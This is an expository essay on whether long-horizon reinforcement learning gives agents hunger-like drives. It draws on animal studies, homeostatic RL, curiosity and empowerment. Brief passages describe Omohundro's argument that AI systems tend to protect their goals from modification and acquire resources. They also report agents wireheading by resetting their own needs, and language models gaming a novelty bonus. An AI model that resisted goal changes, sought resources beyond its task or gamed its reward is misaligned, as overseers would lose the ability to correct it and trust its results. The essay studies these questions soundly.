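# Whether long-horizon reinforcement learning produces drive-like persistent motivations

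## What a drive is and what would count as one in a trained agent

In the study of animal behaviour, a drive is an internal state, such as hunger, thirst or fatigue, that registers a need and pushes the animal to meet it. Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does. Some agents trained this way work at long tasks with limited fuel, money or time. It is an open question whether they acquire anything that works like hunger, or only behave as if they had.

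A hungry mouse and a program with a limited budget can both look as if they are responding to scarcity. The mouse searches for food, takes risks to reach it and passes up other rewards. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) found that the hungrier male mice were, the less time they spent mating with a receptive female, as long as there was food in the cage. The program reads "budget left: 10" and finishes its work in fewer steps. But the mouse was hungry before the food appeared and will still be hungry if someone moves it to another cage, while the program may only be reading a number and acting on it, and may stop hurrying if someone deletes the line.

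### Reinforcement learning and its long horizons

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic set-up as a loop. An agent receives an observation from its environment, updates an internal state that summarises what it has observed so far, and chooses an action. The environment then responds with a new observation. The policy is the rule that turns the internal state into an action, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The reward is a number that scores each step by criteria the designer chooses. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a start state to an end or a reset.

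Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less. In the standard form, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) sets out, each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ strongly affects how much reason an agent has to save. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.003 per cent of its value, and at γ = 0.99 it keeps about 37 per cent. An agent trained with γ = 0.9 therefore has almost no reason to conserve fuel that it will need 100 steps later.

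In this scheme, the agent's internal state is a summary of the past, and training shapes it only as far as that increases the return. Nothing in the scheme makes that state a need. Reward shapes the policy during training, but the finished policy usually runs without it. If the policy still gathers or saves a resource, it does so because of what the network learned in training.

People use "long horizon" for at least three things. The most common is a long episode. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires. In a long episode, a store of energy or money has time to run low, so the agent starts to benefit from tracking it. "Long horizon" can also mean that rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. The two properties can occur separately, since a short board game may give a score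 only at the end and a very long episode can give a reward at every step. Delay makes fuel and other intermediate goods valuable for what they lead to, but it also weakens the training signal. The same survey finds that a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks lengthen.

Step counts can mislead here. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two had any external effect, and notes that repeated failures can stretch a task from 20 operations to 80.

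The remaining meaning is long operation after training, which most resembles an animal's life but is also the rarest. According to *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), deployed language-model agents still work within one context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and then stop until a person restarts them. An agent may therefore have trained on very long episodes and still begin every job with an empty memory.

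### Needs, and three things called drives

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) defines a need as the distance between the body's present state and its setpoint, the best level for a regulated quantity such as stored energy. It defines a drive as the process that links the need to behaviour. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* treats need as the present deficit and motivation as need accumulated over time, so the two can differ. In its simulations, the accumulated quantity drives eating.

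Fatigue, by contrast, rises with effort already spent and leads to ending an activity or switching to a different one. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines a drive as an influence that determines whether current behaviour continues, stops or changes, which includes fatigue. Shkolnikov proposes that AI agents could carry such a drive from task to task, but the experiments, which use a simulated "bacterium" with a twenty-parameter controller, do not test this.

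In writing about AI, the word "drive" has at least three uses, including built-in drives and learned drives. A built-in drive is a need that designers write into the reward, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for reducing its own deficit. We should expect to find such a drive in the trained agent. A learned drive would be an internal state that no one specified, but that training produced because it helped the agent earn return. The line between the two is blurred even in animals. Burton and Balleine (2022) report in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that food-deprived rat pups did not search for food unless they had eaten while deprived before. Searching for food therefore seems to require experience, even though the need for it is innate.

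*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses "drive" in a different sense. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and their goals from modification, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They are means to an end, since energy and continued existence usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. The argument doesn't require anything inside the system to run low, and unlike a mouse that stops eating once it is fed, a system with an open-ended goal can nearly always use more energy. Omohundro's drives should also disappear once they no longer serve the goal, unless training has turned the means into an end, as may have happened with agents that keep hoarding keys they have no use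 for.

### Four criteria

Biology does not supply a ready-made test. The 2021 perspective *Internal State* calls the existing definition of its own subject "fluid and ill-defined". Work on hunger does, however, suggest what to ask of a trained agent. A learned internal state counts as drive-like if it meets four criteria:

1. It tracks a shortage or surplus of some resource.
2. Altering it changes many kinds of behaviour.
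3. It outlasts the cue that set it off, and it crosses from one task to the next.
4. It still operates in tasks where the agent never trained, or where acting on it earns nothing.

Finding that an agent hoards or hurries does not by itself show that an internal state causes the behaviour, or that such a state persists and carries over.

Tracking is the weakest requirement, since a network can represent its battery level accurately without using that information, so the second criterion calls for intervention. In mice the usual target is the AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that fire more when the animal is short of food. Switching them on in a fed mouse makes it eat, but it also makes the mouse less anxious, as *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* found. Switching them off in a fasting mouse reduces the boldness that fasting brings. *Understanding how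 discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* lists further effects of hunger on pain, reproduction, movement and stress hormones.

The setting affects how broad the effect appears. When Burnett's team removed the food from the cage, the males spent about as much time mating regardless of how hungry they were. An experiment that offers no way to relieve the shortage might therefore miss a real drive.

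Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) tested persistence unusually directly in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*. They used light to activate the hunger neurons of fed mice for an hour with no food in the cage, then switched the light off and brought in food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after a night's fast. One minute of light was enough to raise their intake, and a half-hour gap between light and food weakened the effect only modestly. The mice also worked for food, averaging 223 presses on a lever that delivered it and 28 on a lever that did nothing.

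The same procedure failed with thirst neurons. Mice drank heavily while the light was on, but an hour of light beforehand had no effect on later drinking. Thirst should still count as a drive, because a thirsty mouse normally lacks water, and that lack presumably keeps the neurons firing. These mice were not short of water, so nothing sustained the state after the light went off. The third criterion requires only that something sustain the state once the cue has gone. The body can do this in an animal, but an artificial agent would have to rely on the network's own activity or some stored memory.

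### Outcome devaluation, or how to tell a motivation from a habit

Psychologists have a well-developed test for behaviour that earns nothing. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the experiment in which Adams and Dickinson first reported the outcome devaluation effect in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. After the rats ate the pellets, the experimenters injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill, and repeated this until the rats ate fewer pellets. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it delivered nothing. They pressed less than rats that had received the pellets and the illness at separate times.

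The rats get no pellets in the last stage, so they cannot be learning there that pressing now brings something nasty. They must already connect the lever with the pellet, and press according to how much they value the pellet. Psychologists call this goal-directed action. If pressing is a habit, the rat keeps doing it even though it would refuse to eat the pellet, as Bouton (2021) describes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. Experimenters can also make a food less appealing without causing illness, by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice given limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour of liquid food they had worked for than after filling up on another flavour.

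Hunger often has no immediate effect on lever pressing. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) describe a study in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, then tested them hungry without delivering any food. Hunger made no detectable difference, except in rats that had already eaten that food while hungry. Lopez and Paredes-Olay found the same pattern with thirst. So even an undoubted drive does not directly affect every learned action; the animal first has to learn what the food is worth in that state. An artificial agent that ignores a new kind of fuel when its store is low may likewise never have had the chance to learn that the fuel fills the store, and a fair test would give it that chance.

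Rescorla got a different result. His rats worked less for a food after it had been paired with illness once, even though they hadn't tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues think that whether rats need a second taste depends on how close the action is to the reward. Their thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, a chain pull and a lever press, to get sucrose. After one bout of illness, the rats performed the second action less, but they performed the first less only if they had tasted the sucrose again. If something similar holds for machines, which is a guess, the early steps of a long task would be a poor place to look for a change of need.

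Long training can turn actions into habits, but repetition alone does not determine whether it does. In Bouton's laboratory, rats trained to press a lever during a tone were still goal-directed after 66 sessions when only about half the tones brought a pellet, but pressing became a habit when every tone brought one. Habits also depended on the place where they formed. In a different chamber, the habitual lever press again became sensitive to a loss in the pellet's value, while goal-directed actions remained goal-directed.

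If a trained agent still collects a resource in a task where the resource is worthless, the cause could be either a drive or a habit. To tell them apart, the experimenter also has to fill the agent's store of the resource, which should reduce the collecting if a drive causes it but not if a habit does. This test is not conclusive, since Burton and Balleine hold that changes in motivational state act directly on habits too. Blocking the agent's usual route to the resource is a better test, because a habit is a fixed response to a cue and an agent acting only from habit could not select a new way to get the same thing.

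### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Habit is one alternative explanation for behavior that looks like a drive, but the most serious is probably planning. An agent that can predict a fuel shortage tomorrow will save fuel today, and this requires no lasting state beyond its estimate of what the task requires. If planning explains the saving, making the fuel worthless should end it, but only if the agent can tell that the fuel is worthless. An agent that is unsure has good reason to keep a reserve. Plans and drives can also occur together. The rat at the lever is in a sense carrying out a plan, and hunger makes the plan worth carrying out. For an artificial agent, the main question is whether anything other than the current task makes the resource valuable.

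A language model can also economise simply because it obeys a stated number. If it reads "budget left: 10" and wraps up, it is in effect following an instruction. Showing it a false number does little to distinguish this from a drive, because a drive that relied on the number would be misled too, just as stimulating the right neurons with light makes a fed mouse eat. A more informative test is to remove the number partway through, or start an unrelated task with no budget, and see whether the model keeps economising.

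Language models have also learned from human writing, in which people grow careful when they run short of money and desperate when they run short of food. A model could reproduce that pattern without any reinforcement learning on scarcity. Describing the shortage in neutral terms, with no mention of hunger or money, should weaken behaviour learned from such writing. Running the same test on the model as it was before reinforcement learning gives more direct evidence of where the behaviour came from. If the earlier version hoards just as much, an internal state may still be causing the hoarding, but long-horizon training did not produce it.

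## Reward as the reduction of a need in homeostatic reinforcement learning

The best-developed model of a built-in drive comes from the computational neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, who defined reward as the reduction of a need. This definition connects reinforcement learning, which normally takes the reward as given, with theories of homeostasis, the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar. Those theories describe how an animal corrects a shortage but not how it learns where to find food. Keramati and Gutkin introduced the model in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and developed it much further in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

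The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in 1943 that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce drives. Hull's theory lost support partly because it could not explain why animals prepare for a shortage they do not yet have, or why they work for things like money that reduce no drive directly. Keramati and Gutkin address both problems with a learning algorithm that values actions by the future drive reduction they are expected to bring.

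### From a need to a reward

The model starts with a list of internal variables, h₁, h₂ and so on, which might stand for glucose, water and body temperature. Each has a setpoint, h*₁, h*₂ and so on. The drive D is a single number for how far the whole body is from its setpoints:

D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive rises as a shortage grows. If both are 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin mostly use n > m > 1, which makes a large shortage disproportionately bad. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

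r_t = D_t − D_(t+1)

Take a single need with a setpoint of 10, and let n = 4 and m = 2. The drive is then the square of the distance from 10. A meal of 3 units has these effects:

| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The food is the same in each row, and only the need differs. The last row shows why such an agent stops eating. An agent that earned a fixed reward per meal would have no reason to stop.

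The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent observes its internal levels along with its surroundings, so it can learn to go to food in one state and to water in another. It can also learn to value things that lead to food, which solves Hull's problem of explaining why money motivates people.

### Why discounting matters

Suppose the agent's drive takes the values D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. With a discount factor γ, its return is

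(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, once with weight −1 and once with weight γ, so altogether it contributes −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way D₂ contributes −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting all the terms gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its initial deviation from the setpoint, so it can raise its return only by shrinking the sum in brackets. That sum is its total deviation over time, weighted toward the near future. Seeking reward is therefore the same objective as keeping the body stable.

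This holds only if γ is below 1. At γ = 1 the intermediate drives cancel, and the return is just the first drive minus the last. For example, suppose two agents start at level 2, with a drive of 64, and are both at the setpoint of 10 three steps later. The first eats at once and stays at 10. The second starves until it reaches level 0, where its drive is 100, waits a step and then eats enough to reach 10. Without discounting, both get a return of 64. At γ = 0.9, the first still gets 64, but the second gets 45.

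Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future. Their argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An agent penalized at every step in proportion to its current drive would have good reason to eat early even without discounting (γ = 1). There is still a practical case for rewarding the change in drive. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared the homeostatic rewards from earlier studies and found that this one performed best.

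The derivation also describes the best possible policy, which an agent may not follow while it is still learning. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent could raise or lower a single internal variable by one unit at a time, starting 30 units from its setpoint. Over a million steps, the variable never moved more than 40 units from the setpoint, and removing the discounting did not change the general result. The agent stayed within this range because a random walk tends to double back, and each time it did, the agent had already learned that the last step outwards brought negative reward.

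### How well the model fits animals

Several patterns follow from the shape of the drive function. A bigger portion is worth more, up to the setpoint, and any portion is worth more to a hungrier animal. Rats likewise work harder for a larger reward, and harder for food the longer they have gone without it. Needs also compete. If the agent at level 2 is equally short of water, the reward for a 3-unit meal falls from 39 to about 22, because eating does not reduce thirst, which now makes up much of the total drive. In animals, a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, as it did in Burnett's mice when there was food in the cage. The model's agents are also risk-averse. At level 2, the reward for a guaranteed 3 units is 39, while the average reward for an even chance of 6 units or nothing is 30.

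These matches are qualitative, and Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents to produce them. Showing that one simple function can account for the patterns is useful, but it is fairly weak evidence that a brain computes anything like that function.

Their simulation of alcohol tolerance is a harder test because the agent has to learn the behaviour. Alcohol lowers body temperature. When experimenters gave animals a distinctive cue before each daily injection, the drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agent could either start a warming response at the cue or do nothing. It too learned to start warming, and it overheated when the injection did not come. A thermostat could not do this, because there is no deviation to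 correct when the cue appears. In this model, then, a drive can lead an agent to act before a need arises, so acting early does not by itself show that the agent is planning instead of following a drive.

The theory needs an extra assumption to explain some other findings. Food injected into a vein relieves hunger, but animals will not work for it. Thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water switched to a new key if it delivered water to the mouth, but ignored it if the water went straight to the stomach. On the definition above, the water should be equally rewarding either way. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain calculates reward from an estimate, based on taste and smell, of what the food or water will do, while the body's actual level depends on what arrives. With this addition, the simulated agents behave like the real animals, and when they stop drinking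 depends on the total amount of water, regardless of how it enters the body. Presumably the brain must be able to correct its estimate. In their review of the theory, Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

To explain overeating, the model needs another repair, an extra reward T for very tasty food regardless of need. In the example, the reward becomes the fall in the square of the shortage plus T, which is equivalent to raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal. If T is 12 and the meal is 3 units, the agent behaves as though its setpoint were 12. At level 10, the reward for the meal rises from −9 to 3, so the agent eats. This equivalence will matter for artificial agents too, since any bonus for collecting a resource can look from outside like a bigger need for it. As an account of human overeating,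 however, adding T more or less assumes what it is meant to explain.

Keramati and Gutkin also listed predictions that would count against the model if they failed. If a lever suddenly delivers an eighth of the usual portion, the animal should press in a short burst before settling at a steady rate. A simpler controller that acts only when a level falls below the setpoint would go straight to a new steady rate. They also acknowledge that the theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated quantity. It does not cover companionship or novelty, and designers of artificial agents usually reward novelty directly through curiosity bonuses.

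### Bodies that run down

In the original model, the body stays as it is when the agent does nothing, so an agent that reached its setpoint could stop acting for good. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, changed this by letting the internal levels drift all the time, and by making time itself continuous. The equivalence survives. If V is the agent's future discounted reward, d its present drive and J its discounted drive added up over the rest of its life, then

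V = d + ln(γ) J

Since ln(γ) is negative, raising V means lowering J, as before.

Their agent also gets tired. Muscle fatigue builds up as it moves without resting. Past one threshold it can't run, and past a higher one it can't walk. After too long without sleep, it can only sleep. Some of its resting is therefore compulsory and is little evidence of motivation. The agent also started with no knowledge of its own body. It trained one neural network to predict how its levels would change and another to estimate J. By the end of training, the estimated J was lower near whichever resource the agent lacked, so it had learned to associate places with its needs. The evidence is a set of maps from one simulated world without randomness, with no survival figures and no other agents for comparison. The work is a proof of concept, as Laurencon and colleagues say.

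### One learner per need

A single D adds all the agent's needs together before the agent learns anything. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested combining them later, when the agent chooses a move. Agents lived in a small grid world with four resources in different places. Their four internal levels started at 0.5, had setpoints of 5 and fell slowly, and each agent had a single episode of 30,000 steps to learn to manage them. One design used a single network with the standard drive, again with n = 4 and m = 2. The other used four smaller networks with about the same number of parameters in total. Each of these received the agent's full observations but was rewarded for only one need. To choose a move, the agent added up the four networks' values for each possible move.

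The single network did better the longer it spent making random moves at the start. The four-part agent did about as well as the best single networks with almost no random moves, probably because whenever one need determined its movements, the other three networks were exposed to places they would not have chosen. Halfway through, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The single network lost control of the other three needs and did not clearly recover, while the four-part agent kept regulating them. In a larger set of simulations, the same team's *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) found that modular agents also coped better as the number of needs grew.

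In the 2022 experiments, Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.5 for both designs, the value at which the single network worked best. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away keeps about 0.1 per cent of its value. The agents regulated four needs for thousands of steps, even though rewards more than a few steps away carried almost no weight. Their behaviour persisted because their internal levels kept falling. Lasting need-driven behaviour therefore doesn't require far-sighted training, at least in a small world where the resources never run out.

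### Simulated animals that have to walk to their food

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) gave their agent a more demanding body. It was a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints, and it had to learn how to walk as well as what to eat. Red and blue balls supplied two nutrients, and the animal died if the level of either one rose or fell too far from its setpoint. Apart from small penalties for bad posture and effort, the whole reward was the reduction of drive, and the animal learned to walk because food was out of reach.

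After training, Yoshida's team froze the network and ran an experiment that biologists use on real animals. Each animal gets food with a fixed, unbalanced mixture of two nutrients, so it has to eat too much of one or too little of the other. Locusts show three kinds of compromise. Some eat until they are as close as possible to the ideal total, some accept an excess of one nutrient equal to the shortage of the other, and some regulate one nutrient and ignore the other. The simulated animals reproduced all three, though the differences arose because the team wrote a different metabolism for each. The team could also move an animal from the first pattern towards the last by making one nutrient count up to sixteen times as much as the other in the drive.

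The most informative result came from a test in which the food was mostly the red nutrient. The animals that should have come closest to the ideal overate by more than the theory predicts. During training, eating blue balls had corrected a shortage of the blue nutrient. In the test, balls of every colour had the same mostly red contents, and Yoshida's team think that the animals kept collecting blue ones to fix a shortage that the balls barely reduced. If so, the need still worked as designed, but the learned way of meeting it was out of date. The animals' networks were frozen, so they could not learn the new value of a blue ball, unlike Balleine's rats, which could taste the food again. An observer who saw only the red nutrient building up might have mistaken this for a drive to hoard red.

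A trained agent can also store resources because storing serves a need it already has. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes simulated foragers that were penalized only for deviating from their setpoints and for moving. They stocked up when resources were sparse, without needing a separate urge to stockpile.

In all of these agents, the level of the need is stored in a simulated body and given to the network as an input. A trained policy normally runs without access to its reward, but these agents are a partial exception. Yoshida (2025) points out that because the reward is a function of the internal levels, an agent that senses those levels over time also has implicit information about its reward. The need therefore persists because the simulated body stores its level. These experiments don't show whether the network would keep track of a shortage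 by itself, and testing this would require hiding the internal levels from it.

### Agents that satisfy the need and fail the task

The agents described so far could relieve a need only in the way their designers intended. In some runs of *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), agents could also take an action that reset all their needs to zero and did nothing else. Interfering with one's own reward signal in this way is known as wireheading. The main task was DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent was rewarded for reaching the goal and also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, usually grew a little with every step and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75.

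Agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 training runs when the reset was available, and in 71 of 80 runs from the same random starting points when it was not. In a second task that also involved a key and a locked door, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

This is surprising because the reward didn't favour giving up on the task. By the derivation above, the most reward an agent can get from reducing its needs over an episode is the drive it started with, 0.75, however often it presses reset. Reaching the goal adds more reward. Metoyer checked 200 DoorKey layouts and found a route worth at least 1.46 on each one, while the trained agents averaged about 0.7. The best routes did use the reset, but only once or twice on the way to the goal.

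These agents chose almost at random rather than pressing reset compulsively. When their needs grew slowly, they pressed it less often than a purely random agent would. Metoyer's untested explanation is that random behaviour already triggers the reset often enough to keep the needs low. The agent would then get nearly all the need reward without learning anything, and the rare reward for reaching the goal would have little influence on training among the frequent small need rewards.

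Penalising each press fixed the problem when the penalty was large enough. In DoorKey, agents solved the task in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would rescue only about 3 runs. With that penalty, agents in 7 of the 20 runs still averaged at least one press per episode, so they could solve the task without giving up pressing entirely. Learning was still slower than with no reset at all.

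The same experiments give little sign that the needs acted as drives. With identical training settings, agents with only the goal reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, and adding the needs without the reset raised this to all 20. But agents whose needs never grew back after being met learned about as fast as those whose needs did. The improvement seems to have come from one-time rewards for the key and the door, and Metoyer detected no further benefit from the growing pressure of an unmet need.

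In the other result, most of the agents without the reset whose needs grew quickly ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key in DoorKey. This relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum, and at the fastest growth rate it earned the agents a negative return. The behaviour disappeared when Metoyer turned off a standard step that rescales the learning signal, and in the second task it nearly always died out during training. Behaviour that looks like an obsession with a resource can evidently depend on a detail of the learning algorithm. The experiments covered only two small tasks and one algorithm, so it is not known how common this is.

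### The designer supplies the need

Metoyer explicitly makes no claim about evolved or learned rewards, and the same restriction applies to the rest of this work. Someone chose each setpoint, decided how steeply the drive should rise, and included the internal levels in the agent's inputs. The agents learned how to meet their needs, in one case starting with how to walk, but the needs were present from the first step of training.

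Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets the setpoints and exponents in animals, which places the origin of the drive outside their model. Their theory explains how a drive can steer learning once an agent has one. To test whether training can produce a drive, a designer would have to base the reward on something other than the need and let the agent run short of a resource during training.

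## Curiosity and empowerment as built-in drives

Curiosity and empowerment are the best-known built-in drives that have no setpoint. A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations that it cannot yet predict or has rarely met. An empowerment bonus rewards it for reaching situations from which it could bring about many different outcomes. Researchers call both intrinsic rewards because they come from the agent's own learning system and not from the task. An agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to collect fuel and money, even though neither reward formula includes them.

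### Rewarding prediction errors

An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long maze may never get there by moving at random, and then it has nothing to learn from. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, dealt with this by adding a reward for surprise. They gave the agent two extra networks. One receives two successive views and infers which action the agent took between them. In learning to do this, it also learns a compressed description of each view, φ, which keeps mainly what the agent's actions can affect. The other network predicts the next description from the current one and the chosen action. The curiosity reward is the squared error of that prediction:

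curiosity reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ − actual φ‖²

The constant η sets the size of the bonus, and the agent learns to maximise the bonus plus the task reward.

In a maze from the video game *Doom*, the task reward was one point for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When agents started about 270 steps from the vest, the curious ones always learned to find it, while those with only the task reward never did. From 350 steps away, curious agents succeeded in about two-thirds of a small number of runs.

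The bonus fades because the predicting network trains on whatever the agent encounters. As a room becomes familiar, the prediction error shrinks, and so does the reward for going there. The value of a room therefore depends on the agent's history, much as the value of a meal depends on how recently an animal ate. Unlike hunger, which returns, this kind of curiosity runs out unless the agent keeps encountering new things, because a familiar room normally stays familiar.

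Curiosity can also produce behaviour that looks like a different drive. Pathak's team trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It got about 30 per cent of the way through the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. They suggest that an agent that dies early sees only scenes it already knows. If so, the agent learned to avoid death without any reward for survival, because dying kept it from reaching new scenes.

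### The noise trap

An agent rewarded for prediction error may never stop watching television static, because no amount of experience makes the next picture predictable and so the bonus never fades. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both the raw error reward and a remedy in 1991. The remedy is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions, which falls to zero for static and for anything the agent has mastered. Improvement was hard to compute at scale, so Pathak's team relied on φ, which should leave out static because static doesn't help to identify the agent's action. When they replaced 40 per cent of the agent's view with noise, it still found the vest every time, while an agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

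This doesn't help when the noise affects the agent's own actions. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested a next-observation bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether one more step would take it into the other room.

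Their own method, random network distillation, changes what the network has to predict. A target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A predictor network learns to produce the same numbers, and its error is the bonus. The numbers are arbitrary but always the same for a given observation, so the bonus no longer depends on whether the agent can predict which room comes next. The average score was 8,152 with this bonus, 2,497 with no bonus and 400 with the next-observation bonus. The average human score was 4,753.

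Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept exposing itself to danger, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues think this may be because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. The reward contains nothing about risk, though an observer might call this behavior a taste for it.

The agent was also bad at saving keys. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door and then disappears. To get through the last two doors, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda's team concluded that the novelty bonus gave too little incentive to save keys, and the agent only rarely stumbled on the right strategy. So this form of curiosity does not lead to hoarding, and it probably encourages the agent to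 use what it has.

### Novelty bonuses in current training

The methods from 2017 and 2018 are still in use. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) builds on random network distillation, which it describes as already a strong exploration method. Recent theoretical work also examines more carefully what a bonus achieves. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which every policy that maximises a count-based bonus (one that is larger for rarely seen observations) skips a chance to inspect.

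These bonuses are now also used to train language models. A model trained on mathematics by checking its final answer has the same problem as the agent in the maze, since it gets no reward until it happens to succeed. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) includes intrinsic motivation among five ways to make such models explore. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists the bonuses researchers have tried, including random network distillation and novelty scores computed from a model's internal activity.

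Designers usually keep these bonuses small or conditional. *CDE* (2025) caps the bonus for surprising answers at a fraction of the task reward, and *Count Counts* (2025) scales down a count-based bonus. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards unusual reasoning only if the answer is correct. Punjwani and Goldblum (*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, 2026) impose the same condition because they found that a model with an unconditional bonus could raise its reward by "generating novel garbage". Even with the condition, adding the bonus directly to ordinary training made answers more varied but lowered scores on tests of general knowledge.

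The bonus can still help with long tasks. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026), a language-model agent learned to mix paints in a simulated science laboratory. Versions trained with different bonuses reached about the same final performance, while a version trained with no bonus levelled off at a lower one.

### Empowerment as a count of possible futures

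Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. As *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) restates it, empowerment is the channel capacity between a sequence of n actions and the state n steps later:

empowerment(s) = max I(a₁ … aₙ ; sₙ), starting from state s

Here I is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about where the agent ends up. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions.

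If each action has only one possible result, an agent's empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinct outcomes it can reach, because the maximum comes from spreading its choices evenly over those outcomes. Empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits at a junction with five reachable outcomes and 1 bit at a dead end with two. A television showing static adds nothing, because the agent's actions do not affect the picture, so exact empowerment avoids the noise trap.

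Spare energy raises empowerment. Suppose an agent in a long corridor can stay put or move one cell left or right at each step. Each move uses one unit of energy, the horizon n is 8 steps, and only the agent's final position counts as an outcome.

| Stored energy | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 8 | 17 | 4.09 bits |
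| 20 | 17 | 4.09 bits |

The first unit of energy adds 1.58 bits of empowerment, the eighth adds about 0.18, and anything beyond the eighth adds nothing. From outside, this would look a lot like hunger and satiety. But no one chose the setpoint. It depends on how far ahead the calculation runs, so doubling that horizon would make the agent store twice as much energy.

Keys affect empowerment in a similar way. Suppose an agent can reach five cells freely, and two locked doors each lead to three more. Without a key, its empowerment is 2.32 bits. With a single-use key, it can reach any of 11 cells, which is 3.46 bits. Once it has used the key to open one door, it can reach 8 cells, or 3 bits. An empowerment bonus therefore rewards the agent for picking up the key and then for not using it, which is roughly the habit that Burda's agent lacked. Theorems on power-seeking address whether ordinary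 task rewards also favour keeping options open.

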